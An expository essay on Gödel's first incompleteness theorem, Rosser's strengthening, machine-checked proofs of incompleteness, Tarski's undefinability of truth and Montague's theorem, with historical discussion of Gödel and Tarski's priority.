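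If T proves φ, then T also proves Prov(⌜φ⌝). This rule does not imply that T proves the sentence φ → Prov(⌜φ⌝). If T proved G → Prov(⌜G⌝), it would also prove ¬G, because by the lemma T proves G → ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

### Why G is true

If T is consistent, then G is true in N, even if T is not sound or ω-consistent.

Consistency alone implies that T does not prove G. So no number codes a proof of G, and ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) is true in N. The equivalence between ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) and G is also true in N, because Q proves it and Q is sound. So G is true, and if a consistent theory proves ¬G, it proves a false sentence.

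This also follows from the form of G, which is equivalent to ∀y¬Prf(y, ⌜G⌝). A program can check each case of this generalization, so if it were false, Q could prove that some particular number is a counterexample. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has the same form. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and Q can refute the conjecture with a proof that checks the finitely many ways of writing that number as a sum. So a proof that Q does not refute Goldbach's conjecture would also show that the conjecture is true.

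G is equivalent to the claim that a particular polynomial equation with integer coefficients has no solution in the natural numbers. This follows from a proof that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, which implies that every sentence of G's logical form is equivalent to a claim of this kind. The equation for G would be enormous, but it would involve only numbers.

The argument that G is true depends on the premise that T is consistent. We can justify this premise for PA, since the axioms of PA are true in N. But for an arbitrary T, we can conclude only that if T is consistent, then G is true.

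### Adding G as an axiom

Since G is true and PA does not prove it, we might add it to PA as an axiom. The resulting theory, PA + G, is sound and proves G. G is equivalent to the claim that *PA* does not prove G, so a proof of G in PA + G does not contradict it.

The new theory has more proofs than PA, so it needs a new formula Prf₁(x, y). A program that checks proofs in PA + G does the same as before but also accepts G as an axiom. From Prf₁ we get a new provability predicate, Prov₁(x), and the lemma then gives a new sentence:

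G₁ ↔ ¬Prov₁(⌜G₁⌝).

PA + G proves neither G₁ nor ¬G₁. It does prove G, so G₁ and G are different sentences. PA cannot decide G₁ either, because PA + G proves everything PA proves.

We can add G₁ as well, which leads to G₂, and so on. Adding all of these sentences at once does not give a complete theory either. If we write Prf₁ in the obvious way, it contains the numeral for ⌜G⌝, which is longer than G, so G₁ is longer than G. Likewise, G₂ is longer than G₁. A program can therefore check whether a given sentence is on the list by writing out G, G₁, G₂ and so on until they are longer than that sentence. So PA with the whole list added is still effectively axiomatized, and it has a Gödel sentence of its own.

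So the theorem does not supply a sentence that no theory can prove, but a sentence's being provable in some theory does not always help in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some arithmetical truths are not provable even in ZFC, the standard system of set theory, whose axioms are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. Adding such a truth to ZFC as an axiom makes it provable, but the proof would not convince anyone who doubted it.

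Sometimes a stronger theory does give a convincing proof of a statement that PA cannot prove. To build the Goodstein sequence starting from 3, we write 3 in powers of 2 as 2 + 1, replace each 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, which gives 3 again. We then replace each 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and continue, raising the base by 1 each time. The sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. For larger numbers, we also write the exponents, and their exponents, in the current base. Starting from 4, which is 2², the sequence begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps growing for an astronomically long time. Goodstein's theorem is that every such sequence reaches 0. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove this, although it has an ordinary proof in set theory.

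### Adding ¬G as an axiom

We can also add ¬G to PA. The new axiom is false, but PA + ¬G is consistent if PA is, because deriving a contradiction from ¬G in PA would prove G, which is unprovable in PA.

PA + ¬G is ω-inconsistent, because it proves ∃yPrf(y, ⌜G⌝) but also proves ¬Prf(n, ⌜G⌝) for every number n. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent theory has a structure in which all its axioms are true, so PA + ¬G has such a structure, M.

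In M, some object c satisfies Prf(c, ⌜G⌝). For each natural number n, PA proves ¬Prf(n, ⌜G⌝), so c is not a natural number. For each n, PA also proves that everything other than 0, 1, …, n is greater than n, so c is greater than all the natural numbers in M. By axiom 7 of Q, c is the successor of something, which is itself the successor of something, and so on forever without reaching a natural number. The simpler Caesar structure cannot serve as M because PA proves that nothing is its own successor.

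Logicians call a structure such as M a non-standard model of PA. M contains the natural numbers together with extra objects like c. The formula Prf(x, ⌜G⌝) is true of c in M, but c does not code an actual proof, because every actual proof is a finite list of formulas coded by a natural number. G is true in N and false in M, and the axioms of PA are true in both. So the axioms of PA do not describe the natural numbers well enough to exclude structures such as M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same holds for any theory that meets the conditions of Gödel's theorem.

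PA + ¬G also shows that consistency alone is not enough for Gödel's argument, because this theory refutes its own Gödel sentence. We write T′ for the theory, Prov′(x) for its provability predicate and G′ for its Gödel sentence.

1. T′ has ¬G as an axiom, so T′ ⊢ Prov(⌜G⌝). In words, T′ proves that PA proves G.
2. Every proof in PA is also a proof in T′, and PA is strong enough to prove this. So T′ ⊢ Prov′(⌜G⌝).
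3. T′ proves its own axiom ¬G, and whatever is provable is provably provable. So T′ ⊢ Prov′(⌜¬G⌝).
4. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, and PA can prove this too. So T′ ⊢ Prov′(⌜G′⌝).
5. By the lemma, T′ ⊢ ¬G′.

T′ is consistent, but it proves that it is inconsistent. It also disproves G′, which is true, so G′ does not show that T′ is incomplete. Gödel's published theorem does not cover T′, and it left open whether adding false axioms to PA could produce a consistent and complete theory of arithmetic.

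### Rosser's sentence

Rosser ruled this out in 1936 by replacing Prov(x) with a more demanding formula. If neg(x) is the function that takes the code of φ to the code of ¬φ, Prov*(x) is

∃y(Prf(y, x) ∧ ∀z(z < y → ¬Prf(z, neg(x)))).

Prov*(x) means that some number codes a proof of the sentence with code x and that no smaller number codes a proof of its negation. If T is consistent, Prov and Prov* are true in N of the same numbers, because whenever T proves φ it has no proof of ¬φ, and the extra condition is met.

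They differ in what T can prove about them. If T is consistent, Prov* has two properties:

(a) If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ Prov*(⌜φ⌝).

(b) If T ⊢ ¬φ, then T ⊢ ¬Prov*(⌜φ⌝).

To prove (a), let m be the code of a proof of φ. T is consistent, so none of the numbers 0, 1, …, m − 1 codes a proof of ¬φ, and T proves this for each of them. Q proves that these are the only numbers smaller than m. So T proves that m codes a proof of φ and that no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ.

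To prove (b), let k be the code of a proof of ¬φ. None of the numbers 0, 1, …, k codes a proof of φ, and T proves this for each of them. Q proves that any other number is greater than k. So T proves that if some number codes a proof of φ, it is greater than k. But then k is a smaller number that codes a proof of ¬φ, which Prov* excludes.

Applying the fixed-point lemma to ¬Prov*(x) gives a sentence R such that T ⊢ R ↔ ¬Prov*(⌜R⌝). Informally, R means that for every proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code.

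If T ⊢ R, then by (a) T ⊢ Prov*(⌜R⌝), so T ⊢ ¬R. If T ⊢ ¬R, then by (b) T ⊢ ¬Prov*(⌜R⌝), so T ⊢ R. In both cases T is inconsistent, so a consistent T proves neither R nor ¬R.

This is the modern syntactic version of the first incompleteness theorem. It applies to PA + ¬G, which decides its own Gödel sentence but not its own Rosser sentence. Like G, R is true in N when T is consistent, because R has no proofs in T and its claim about all such proofs therefore holds vacuously.

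Property (b) fails for the ordinary Prov(x). In PA + ¬G, refuting G′ does not produce a proof that G′ is unprovable, because the theory does not rule out an object like c, larger than every natural number, that satisfies the formula for being a proof of G′. Such an object does not affect Rosser's argument, because a refutation of R would have an ordinary number k as its code, and c is larger than k, so c could not make Prov*(⌜R⌝) true.

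The same feature makes Prov* a poor way to express consistency. T proves 0 ≠ S0, so by (b) it also proves ¬Prov*(⌜0 = S0⌝). Every consistent T therefore proves its own "consistency" when this is stated with Rosser's predicate instead of the ordinary one. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) reports that Japanese logicians often call this Kreisel's remark.

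### Proofs checked by computer

Textbooks usually spend little time on the claim that some formula represents the relation "m codes a proof of n". *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, for example, observes that one can check proofs mechanically and then appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that anything one can do mechanically is computable in the technical sense. It adds that constructing the relation step by step would avoid this appeal. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, requires that construction.

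Natarajan Shankar produced the first machine-checked proof of the first incompleteness theorem in 1986. Russell O'Connor followed in 2003 and John Harrison in 2009, each with a different proof assistant, and in 2013 Lawrence Paulson announced a proof of both incompleteness theorems. In *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, Popescu and Traytel worked more abstractly, assuming only a partially specified logic and looking for conditions under which the theorems hold, including Rosser's version of the first.

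The latest machine-checked proofs are Saitou and Noguchi's, written in the proof assistant Lean 4. They finished both incompleteness theorems on 4 September 2024 and described the work in a paper two years later. As far as they know, no one else has checked both theorems entirely within arithmetic. They note that O'Connor took some facts needed for the second theorem as axioms, and that Paulson's proof of the second theorem uses finite sets instead of numbers. Both points concern only the second theorem, so they are no reason to doubt the earlier proofs of the first.

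The Lean version of the first theorem assumes even less arithmetic than Q. Its base theory, R₀, has axioms for particular sums, products and inequalities, such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 ≠ 3, and for each number n an axiom listing the numbers smaller than n. It has no general laws of addition or multiplication. The theorem also assumes that T proves no false sentence of the form "some number has property P", where P is a property that a program can check for any given number. A separate Rosser version replaces this assumption with the weaker one that T is consistent.

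Saitou and Noguchi also use a shorter argument for the first theorem, with the diagonal step built in. Consider the formulas φ(x) for which T refutes φ(⌜φ⌝), the result of putting the formula's own code in place of x. A program can list these formulas by listing the theorems of T. Under the assumption just mentioned, it follows that there is a formula ρ(x) such that, for every φ(x),

T ⊢ ρ(⌜φ⌝) if and only if T ⊢ ¬φ(⌜φ⌝).

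Since this holds for every formula with one free variable, it holds for ρ itself:

T ⊢ ρ(⌜ρ⌝) if and only if T ⊢ ¬ρ(⌜ρ⌝).

So T proves both of these sentences or neither, and if T is consistent, it proves neither. This is close to Gödel's 1931 sketch, but with "refutable" in place of "not provable".

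## Tarski's undefinability theorem, 1933 to 1935: the lemma applied to truth

If arithmetic had a formula True(x) that defined truth, we could apply the fixed-point lemma to ¬True(x), just as Gödel's proof applies it to ¬Prov(x). The result would be a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. No such sentence can exist, so the formula can't either. This is the proof of Tarski's theorem in outline. Tarski himself came to the subject by trying to define truth, and he mostly succeeded.

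### Tarski's definition of truth

Tarski's monograph *Pojęcie prawdy w językach nauk dedukcyjnych* ("The Concept of Truth in the Languages of the Deductive Sciences") came out in Warsaw in 1933. Most readers knew it from a German translation, which is dated 1935 but probably didn't appear in a journal until 1936.

Tarski wanted a definition that implies every instance of the T-schema. We cannot simply use the instances themselves as the definition, because there are infinitely many of them and a definition has to be finite. Tarski's solution was to follow the way in which sentences are built up from smaller ones. For the language of arithmetic, four clauses are enough:

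- An equation without variables is true if and only if its two sides have the same value.
- ¬φ is true if and only if φ is not true.
- φ ∧ ψ is true if and only if φ and ψ are both true.
- ∀xφ(x) is true if and only if φ(n) is true for every number n.

The other logical symbols reduce to these. For example, ∃xφ(x) is short for ¬∀x¬φ(x), so it is true if and only if φ(n) is true for at least one n.

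Applied to ∀x∃y(x = y + y), the clauses first tell us that the sentence is true if and only if ∃y(n = y + y) is true for every n. That in turn holds if and only if, for every n, there is a number m such that n equals m + m. So the sentence is true if and only if every number is even, which is the instance of the T-schema we wanted. (Since 1 is not even, the sentence is false.)

Tarski's own clauses are slightly more complicated, because many languages don't have a name for every object. Every natural number has a numeral, but there are too many real numbers for each to have a name. He therefore defined when a sequence of objects *satisfies* a formula with free variables, and he called a sentence true if every sequence satisfies it. In *Na marginesie artykułu prof. Adama Nowaczyka „Zrozumieć Tarskiego”*, Murawski (2014) points out that these sequences are infinite, since a formula can have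 any number of free variables.

Logicians call this kind of definition recursive because it explains the truth of each sentence in terms of the truth of simpler ones. We have just stated the definition in English and could also state it in set theory, but Tarski's theorem implies that we cannot state it in arithmetic.

### The contradiction

Suppose that True(x) is a formula of arithmetic that satisfies the T-schema in N.

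1. If True(x) is a formula of arithmetic, so is ¬True(x).
2. By the semantic version of the fixed-point lemma, there is a sentence L such that N ⊨ L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).
3. L is a sentence of arithmetic, so it has its own instance of the T-schema: N ⊨ True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give N ⊨ L ↔ ¬L.
5. But every sentence of arithmetic is either true in N or false in N, and never both. If L is true, line 4 makes it false, and if L is false, line 4 makes it true.

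The lemma is a theorem, and line 5 is part of what it means to interpret a language in N, so the assumption that True(x) exists must be false.

L is called the liar sentence, after the ancient puzzle about "This sentence is false". Arithmetic does not contain L, because we got it by applying the lemma to ¬True(x), and no formula True(x) exists. So the proof doesn't show a contradiction in arithmetic, any more than the usual proof that √2 is irrational produces a fraction whose square is 2.

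Tarski thought that a consistent definition of truth was impossible for an everyday language like English because it contains the word "true", so he confined his definition to formalized languages. Murawski quotes Tarski's description of these as languages in which the form of an expression uniquely determines its meaning.

We can also read the proof as a method for finding fault with any proposed definition of truth. Given a formula ψ(x), the lemma supplies a sentence θ such that

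N ⊨ θ ↔ ¬ψ(⌜θ⌝).

Either θ is true and ψ does not hold of its code, or θ is false and ψ holds of its code, so in both cases ψ does not define truth.

If the proposed definition of truth is the formula x = 2430, which holds only of the code of 0 = 0, then θ is equivalent to the claim that its own code is not 2430. That claim is correct because θ is a different sentence from 0 = 0, so θ is true, but the formula does not hold of its code. For the formula "x is even", θ is equivalent to the claim that its own code is not even. Its code is even, so θ is false, but the formula holds of its code. If we try Prov(x) as a definition of truth, it fails for G.

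### What a theory can prove about truth

The syntactic version of the theorem concerns a theory T that proves everything Q proves. Suppose T also proves every instance of the T-schema for some formula True(x). By the syntactic version of the lemma,

T ⊢ L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).

The T-schema gives T ⊢ True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so T ⊢ L ↔ ¬L. This is a contradiction in ordinary logic, so T is inconsistent.

This proof doesn't use N, so it applies even to unsound theories such as PA + ¬G. Adding false axioms therefore can't give a consistent theory the whole T-schema. Whatever formula we choose as True(x), T proves that L and True(⌜L⌝) have opposite truth values, so a consistent T not only fails to prove the schema's instance for L but refutes it.

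*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* stresses that T doesn't have to be effectively axiomatized either. T can therefore be true arithmetic, in which a sentence is provable exactly when it is true, so the syntactic version of the theorem turns back into the semantic one.

Tarski's own 1933 statement is closer to the syntactic version. In the part Murawski quotes, Tarski says that if the metatheory (the theory in which we talk about the language) is consistent, no one can use it to construct an adequate definition of truth. The metatheory he had in mind here was no richer than the theory it described.

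### Proving the theorem without the lemma

Salehi shows that, in the semantic version, Tarski's theorem also implies the lemma. For any formula ψ(x), Tarski's theorem says that ¬ψ(x) does not define truth, so there is a sentence θ such that θ and ¬ψ(⌜θ⌝) have opposite truth values. Then θ and ψ(⌜θ⌝) have the same truth value, so θ is a fixed point of ψ.

This explains Salehi's example of a language without multiplication in which "x is not even" has no fixed point. In that example, true sentences have even codes and all other expressions have odd ones, so "x is even" defines truth. Tarski's theorem therefore fails for that language, so the lemma must fail too.

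It also means that a proof of Tarski's theorem that doesn't use the semantic lemma gives a new proof of that lemma. Salehi outlines one that uses Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that no English phrase of fewer than twenty words describes". This phrase has thirteen words, so it seems to describe a number that no phrase of its length can describe.

To turn this into arithmetic, let us say that a formula φ(x) *defines* a number if φ is true of that number and no other. So φ(x) defines n exactly when the sentence ∀z(φ(z) ↔ z = n) is true. A program can compute the code of this sentence from n and the code of φ. If we had a formula True(x), we could therefore write a formula Berry(x, y) meaning "x is the least number that no formula with fewer than y symbols defines". Say that Berry(x, y) has ℓ symbols, and let B(x) be

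∃y(y = SSS0 × S…S0 ∧ Berry(x, y)),

where the second numeral is the one for ℓ. B(x) means that x is the least number that no formula with fewer than 3ℓ symbols defines. (We write 3ℓ as a product because its numeral would be too long.) B(x) itself has about 2ℓ symbols: ℓ for the numeral, ℓ for Berry(x, y), and a few more. That is fewer than 3ℓ.

Only finitely many formulas have fewer than 3ℓ symbols, provided we write the variables as x, x′, x″ and so on, and count each stroke as a symbol. Each formula defines at most one number, so there are numbers that none of them defines. B(x) is true only of the least such number. B(x) therefore defines a number that no formula of its length defines. This is a contradiction, so True(x) does not exist. Salehi uses 6ℓ instead of 3ℓ because his numerals are longer.

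His other example proves that if truth were definable, some function definable in arithmetic would eventually exceed every such function, including itself. He admits that one can dispute whether the Berry proof avoids circularity. B(x) is still about a class of formulas that includes it, although it contains neither its own code nor instructions for computing that code.

In the syntactic version, Tarski's theorem matches the lemma less closely, because it yields only a sentence θ for which T does not *refute* θ ↔ ψ(⌜θ⌝). This is too weak for Gödel's argument, since if ψ(x) is ¬Prov(x) and T is consistent and contains PA, θ could be 0 = S0, which T refutes. Salehi shows that the weaker result is enough for Rosser's argument, so the syntactic version of Tarski's theorem implies the first incompleteness theorem for every consistent, effectively axiomatized T that contains Q.

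### Truth for sentences with few quantifiers

Arithmetic can define truth for large parts of its own language. The simplest part consists of the sentences without quantifiers, such as ¬(0 = S0) ∧ SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0. A program can decide whether this sentence is true by working through its parts and keeping a record:

1. 0 = S0: false
2. ¬(0 = S0): true
3. SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0: true
4. ¬(0 = S0) ∧ SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0: true

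On each line there is either an equation, whose sides the program has computed, or a sentence whose verdict follows from earlier lines by one of Tarski's clauses. If we write 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", the record becomes a finite list of pairs of numbers, and a single number can code it. A program can check whether a given number codes a correct record, so there is a formula Rec(r, x) which means that r codes a correct record ending with the verdict "true" for the sentence with code x. Now let True₀(x) be

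∃rRec(r, x).

For every sentence φ without quantifiers, N ⊨ True₀(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ, and PA proves each of these equivalences.

This method turns Tarski's recursive definition into a single formula only because the records are finite. A record for ∀yφ(y) would need a line for φ(0), a line for φ(1), and so on for every natural number. No natural number codes an infinite list, so no r satisfies Rec(r, x) for a sentence of this kind.

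We can get around this by putting the quantifier into the defining formula instead of the record. If φ(y) has no quantifiers, then ∀yφ(y) is true if and only if

for every n, True₀ holds of the code of φ(n).

A program can compute the code of φ(n) from n, so this is expressible in arithmetic. A sentence ∀y∃zφ(y, z) is true if and only if for every n there is an m such that True₀ holds of the code of φ(n, m). Continuing in this way, we get for each k a formula Trueₖ(x) that defines the set of true sentences with at most k quantifiers, all of them at the front. Every sentence is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, which one of these formulas covers.

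Logicians usually count a row of quantifiers of the same kind as one, because a single number can code several numbers. Murawski states the general result in terms of alternating quantifiers. For sentences with any fixed number of these, truth is definable by a formula with the same number and kind of quantifiers.

The expression "for some k, Trueₖ(x)", which would combine all these formulas into one, is not a formula of arithmetic. The k in Trueₖ is a label for telling the formulas apart, not a variable inside them, so ∃k cannot bind it. Any single formula has a fixed number of quantifiers, while the sentences of arithmetic can have any finite number. Tarski's theorem rules out every other method too, since it shows that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences.

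The partial truth predicates do exist, so the lemma applies to them. For each k it gives a sentence Lₖ such that

N ⊨ Lₖ ↔ ¬Trueₖ(⌜Lₖ⌝).

If Lₖ were false, Trueₖ would hold of its code, but Trueₖ holds only of the codes of true sentences. So Lₖ is true, and Trueₖ does not hold of its code. Since Trueₖ holds of the code of every true sentence with at most k quantifiers, all at the front, Lₖ does not have that form, and there is no paradox.

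### Richer languages

No number codes an infinite record, but a *set* of numbers can serve as one. Suppose we add variables X, Y, Z for sets of numbers to the language of arithmetic, along with the sign ∈ for membership. Then we can define truth for arithmetic as follows:

True(x) if and only if there is a set X of codes of arithmetical sentences such that x ∈ X and X satisfies Tarski's clauses.

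To satisfy the clauses, X must contain the code of ¬φ exactly when it does not contain the code of φ. It must contain the code of ∀yφ(y) exactly when it contains the codes of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and similar conditions hold for equations and for ∧. Exactly one set satisfies them all. If two different sets did, we could pick a sentence with the fewest logical symbols among those on which they disagree. But the clauses determine whether its code is in each set from simpler sentences, on which the two sets agree, so they would have to agree on this sentence too.

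Variables for sets are a large addition to the language, but the definition does not need strong axioms about sets. Murawski's earlier paper *Undefinability vs. Definability of Satisfaction and Truth* gives it in a weak fragment of second-order arithmetic, the theory of numbers and sets of numbers. However, Murawski notes that if a theory can define truth for arithmetic and prove that the definition obeys Tarski's clauses, it can also prove that arithmetic is consistent. This is because the axioms of PA are true and the rules of logic preserve truth, so every theorem of PA is true, while 0 = S0 is not. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so such a theory must go beyond PA.

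The argument that only one set satisfies the clauses also depends on working in N. A non-standard model contains objects like c, larger than every natural number, and some of these satisfy the formula for being a sentence. Murawski reports that in some models no interpretation of "true" satisfies all of Tarski's clauses, while in others many conflicting interpretations do.

Here arithmetic is what Tarski called the *object language*, the language we define truth for, and the language with sets is the *metalanguage*, the language we give the definition in. The metalanguage can also express its own syntax, so Tarski's theorem applies to it too, and it cannot define truth for its own sentences. We can define truth for them in a third language by adding variables for sets of sets of numbers, but we then need a fourth language to define truth for the third. The result is a hierarchy of languages,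 each with a truth predicate for the languages below it.

The liar sentence produces no contradiction in the hierarchy. In the language with sets, the lemma gives a sentence λ equivalent to ¬True(⌜λ⌝), where True is the predicate we have just defined. But True holds only of codes of arithmetical sentences, and λ is not arithmetical because it contains a set variable. So True does not hold of λ's code, and λ is true in the sense defined in the next language.

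The drawback of the hierarchy is that each level needs its own truth predicate, whereas English uses the single word "true" for all sentences. Later alternatives keep a single truth predicate by leaving some sentences without a truth value, or replace truth with probability.

### Gödel, Tarski and the question of priority

Tarski lectured on his definition of truth in Warsaw in October 1930 and in Lwów that December. Jan Łukasiewicz presented Tarski's monograph on it to the Warsaw Scientific Society on 21 March 1931, but it was not printed until 1933. In the meantime, Tarski added the undefinability theorem.

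Tarski explained this in a footnote, which Murawski reproduces. He wrote that he owed the method of proof to Gödel, and that he had inserted the theorem and a sketch of its proof after the monograph had gone to the printer. As far as he knew, Gödel's paper had not yet appeared at the time of Łukasiewicz's presentation. The original version contained only conjectures in the same direction, based partly on his own work and partly on Gödel's short announcement of 1930. Murawski takes Tarski to be claiming that he reached the result independently of Gödel. The footnote supports a weaker claim, that Tarski partly anticipated the result but proved it only once he had Gödel's method.

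Gödel probably knew the result in 1930. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first arrived at incompleteness by noticing that a system cannot define truth for its own language. Undefinability implies incompleteness when T is sound. Some formula of arithmetic defines the set of sentences that T proves, but no formula defines the set of true sentences, so the two sets differ. Since everything T proves is true, there must be a true sentence that T does not prove. T doesn't prove its negation either, because the negation is false.

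This argument shows that undecidable sentences exist but does not produce one. Gödel made the same remark decades later to the logician Hao Wang, recalling that he had "quickly discovered that the concept of arithmetic truth cannot be defined in arithmetic".

Gödel's notebooks from 1930 differ slightly from this account, as von Plato explains in *Can Mathematics Be Proved Consistent?*, an edition of Gödel's shorthand notes. There Gödel defined truth for the sentences of *Principia Mathematica*, proved that every theorem of the system is true, and considered a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. If that sentence were a theorem, it would be true, and hence not a theorem. He saw that the system could express every part of this proof except the definition of truth. After a conference in Königsberg in September 1930, he dropped the concept of truth from his notes on incompleteness and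 rebuilt the proof by elementary means. Von Plato connects the change with Gödel's new emphasis on constructive methods. Murawski offers a compatible explanation, that Gödel avoided the word "true" because he feared the reaction of a profession dominated by Hilbert's ideas.

Neither Gödel nor Tarski claimed priority over the other for the definition of truth, as distinct from the theorem. The two had talked when Tarski visited Vienna in February 1930. In his notebook, Gödel credited Tarski with reaching the idea of such a definition independently, and he repeated this in a letter to Paul Bernays of 2 April 1931.

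Gödel came closest to stating the undefinability theorem that year in a letter to the set theorist Ernst Zermelo. Zermelo had written on 21 September 1931, objecting that Gödel's construction leads to a contradiction if one leaves out the word "provable". Gödel replied, in a letter printed in the edition of Zermelo's works as *Gödel 1931b* (2010), that the contradictory sentence would require a formula for truth, and that the system has no such formula. Zermelo thanked him but was unconvinced, and in *Zermelo s1931d* (2010) he still attributed the result to a "finitistic restriction" on what counts as provable.

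Gödel very likely had the theorem first, but Tarski was the first to publish it with a proof. Gödel's side of the story came out much later, when his exchange with Zermelo was published in 1979, followed by Zermelo's opening letter in *Completing the Gödel-Zermelo correspondence* (1985).

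## Why one proof ends in a truth and the other in a contradiction

Tarski's proof takes any proposed definition of truth and produces a sentence that the definition misclassifies. Gödel's proof does the same with Prov(x). The outcomes differ because Prov(x) only has to pick out the provable sentences, which it can do while leaving out some true ones. A truth predicate has to be right about every sentence, so a single error contradicts the assumption that it defines truth.

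### Missed truths and accepted falsehoods

Say that a formula τ(x) of arithmetic *accepts* a sentence if τ is true in N of the sentence's code. As we saw with Tarski's proof, for any such formula there is a sentence λ such that

N ⊨ λ ↔ ¬τ(⌜λ⌝).

If λ is true, τ misses a truth, and if λ is false, τ accepts a falsehood. Which of these happens depends on τ.

If τ is Prov(x), then λ is the Gödel sentence G. A sound T proves only truths, so Prov accepts no falsehoods, and G has to be a missed truth. Consistency is already enough for this conclusion. If G were an accepted falsehood, T would prove G, and by Gödel's argument only an inconsistent theory does that. (In an inconsistent theory G really is an accepted falsehood, because the theory proves everything.)

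The formula "T does not refute x" makes the opposite error. We can write it as ¬Prov(neg(x)), with the function neg from Rosser's proof. For this formula, λ is true exactly when T does refute it:

λ ↔ Prov(⌜¬λ⌝).

Suppose T is sound. If λ were true, T would prove ¬λ, so ¬λ would also be true, which is impossible. So λ is false. T therefore does not prove ¬λ, which means the formula is true of λ.

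Negating both sides of the equivalence gives ¬λ ↔ ¬Prov(⌜¬λ⌝), so ¬λ is itself a Gödel sentence for T. If T is sound, ¬λ is true but not provable, and λ is false but not refutable. Every provable sentence of a sound theory is true and every true sentence is irrefutable, so the set of truths lies between the provable sentences and the irrefutable ones, both of which are definable in arithmetic. If T were also complete, these two sets would coincide, and "provable" and "not refutable" would both define truth.

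A missed truth can also be provable. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* gives an example that goes back to Rohit Parikh. Let τ(x) be "x has a proof in PA with fewer than n symbols", for a fixed, very large n such as 10¹⁰⁰. Then λ is equivalent to the claim that λ has no proof that short. If λ had such a proof, PA could verify this and so prove ¬λ as well, which would make PA inconsistent. So λ is true and τ misses it. But PA does prove λ, by checking that no string of fewer than n symbols is a proof of λ, though this proof is too long for anyone to write down.

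PA also has a fairly short proof of Prov(⌜λ⌝), the statement that λ is provable, although it has no short proof of λ itself. If λ had no proof at all, it would have no short one, so the search would confirm that no short proof exists, and the record of the search would be a proof of λ. There is no such search for G, because Prov(x) puts no limit on the length of a proof.

### The two proofs side by side

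Here T is sound, and "true" means true in N, as before.

| | Gödel | Tarski |
|---|---|---|
| Formula put into the lemma | ¬Prov(x) | ¬True(x) |
| Why that formula exists | A program can check proofs | Assumed for the sake of argument |
| Fixed point | G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) | L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝) |
| What holds for every φ | Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ | True(⌜φ⌝) → φ and φ → True(⌜φ⌝) |
| If the predicate accepts the fixed point | G is both true and false: impossible | L is both true and false: impossible |
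| If it does not | G is true and T does not prove it: possible | L is true, so the predicate accepts it after all: impossible |
| Conclusion | T misses a truth | True(x) does not exist |

The two proofs proceed the same way until the last case, in which the fixed-point sentence is true but the predicate does not hold of it. Tarski's proof rules this case out using φ → True(⌜φ⌝), the half of the T-schema under which every true sentence satisfies the truth predicate. The matching condition for provability, φ → Prov(⌜φ⌝), would mean that T proves every true sentence, which Gödel's theorem shows is false.

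### Montague's theorem

The comparison changes if we ask what T can prove about its own provability predicate. If T is sound, every instance of Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ is true, but T cannot prove them all. This follows from a theorem Richard Montague published in 1963.

Let K(x) be any formula in the language of T, and consider two conditions on it.

- Reflection: T ⊢ K(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every sentence φ.
- Necessitation: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ K(⌜φ⌝).

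We could read K as "known", "necessary" or "provable". If T meets both conditions, it is inconsistent:

1. By the fixed-point lemma, T ⊢ λ ↔ ¬K(⌜λ⌝).
2. By reflection, T ⊢ K(⌜λ⌝) → λ.
3. Lines 1 and 2 give T ⊢ K(⌜λ⌝) → ¬K(⌜λ⌝), and hence T ⊢ ¬K(⌜λ⌝).
4. Lines 1 and 3 give T ⊢ λ.
5. By necessitation, T ⊢ K(⌜λ⌝), which contradicts line 3.

A theory that proves the whole T-schema meets both conditions, so Montague's theorem implies the syntactic version of Tarski's. Montague's theorem is also stronger, because it replaces the φ → True(⌜φ⌝) half of the schema with a rule that applies only to sentences T proves.

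Prov(x) satisfies necessitation, and Gödel's proof depends on that. A consistent T must therefore fail to prove some instance of reflection, namely Prov(⌜G⌝) → G. If T proved it, lines 1 to 4 would give a proof of G. The instance is still true, because G is true.

*The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019) calls this odd, because anyone who accepts the axioms of T should apparently also accept that whatever T proves is so, yet this does not follow from the axioms. The failure extends beyond unusual sentences like G. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) points out that consistent theories of this kind cannot prove even the weakest instance, Prov(⌜0 = S0⌝) → 0 = S0. Since T refutes 0 = S0, this instance amounts to the claim that T is consistent, which T cannot prove by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

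Suppose T is sound and we add every instance of Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ as a new axiom. The enlarged theory, T⁺, is still sound, and it proves G by lines 1 to 4. But Prov still means provability in T, and T does not prove G, so Prov(⌜G⌝) is false and T⁺ does not prove it. Prov therefore has reflection in T⁺ but no longer has necessitation. The provability predicate of T⁺ itself, like Prov in T, has necessitation but not reflection.

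Limiting necessitation to arithmetical theorems still leads to a contradiction if reflection itself counts as known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) states Montague's theorem for a predicate K meaning "knowable", with four assumptions: whatever is knowable is true, that principle is itself knowable, the theorems of arithmetic are knowable, and so are the logical consequences of anything knowable. The proof first derives λ as above. Since each premise is knowable, it then repeats the same steps inside K and arrives at K(⌜λ⌝). This formalizes the paradox of the knower, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not known by anyone."

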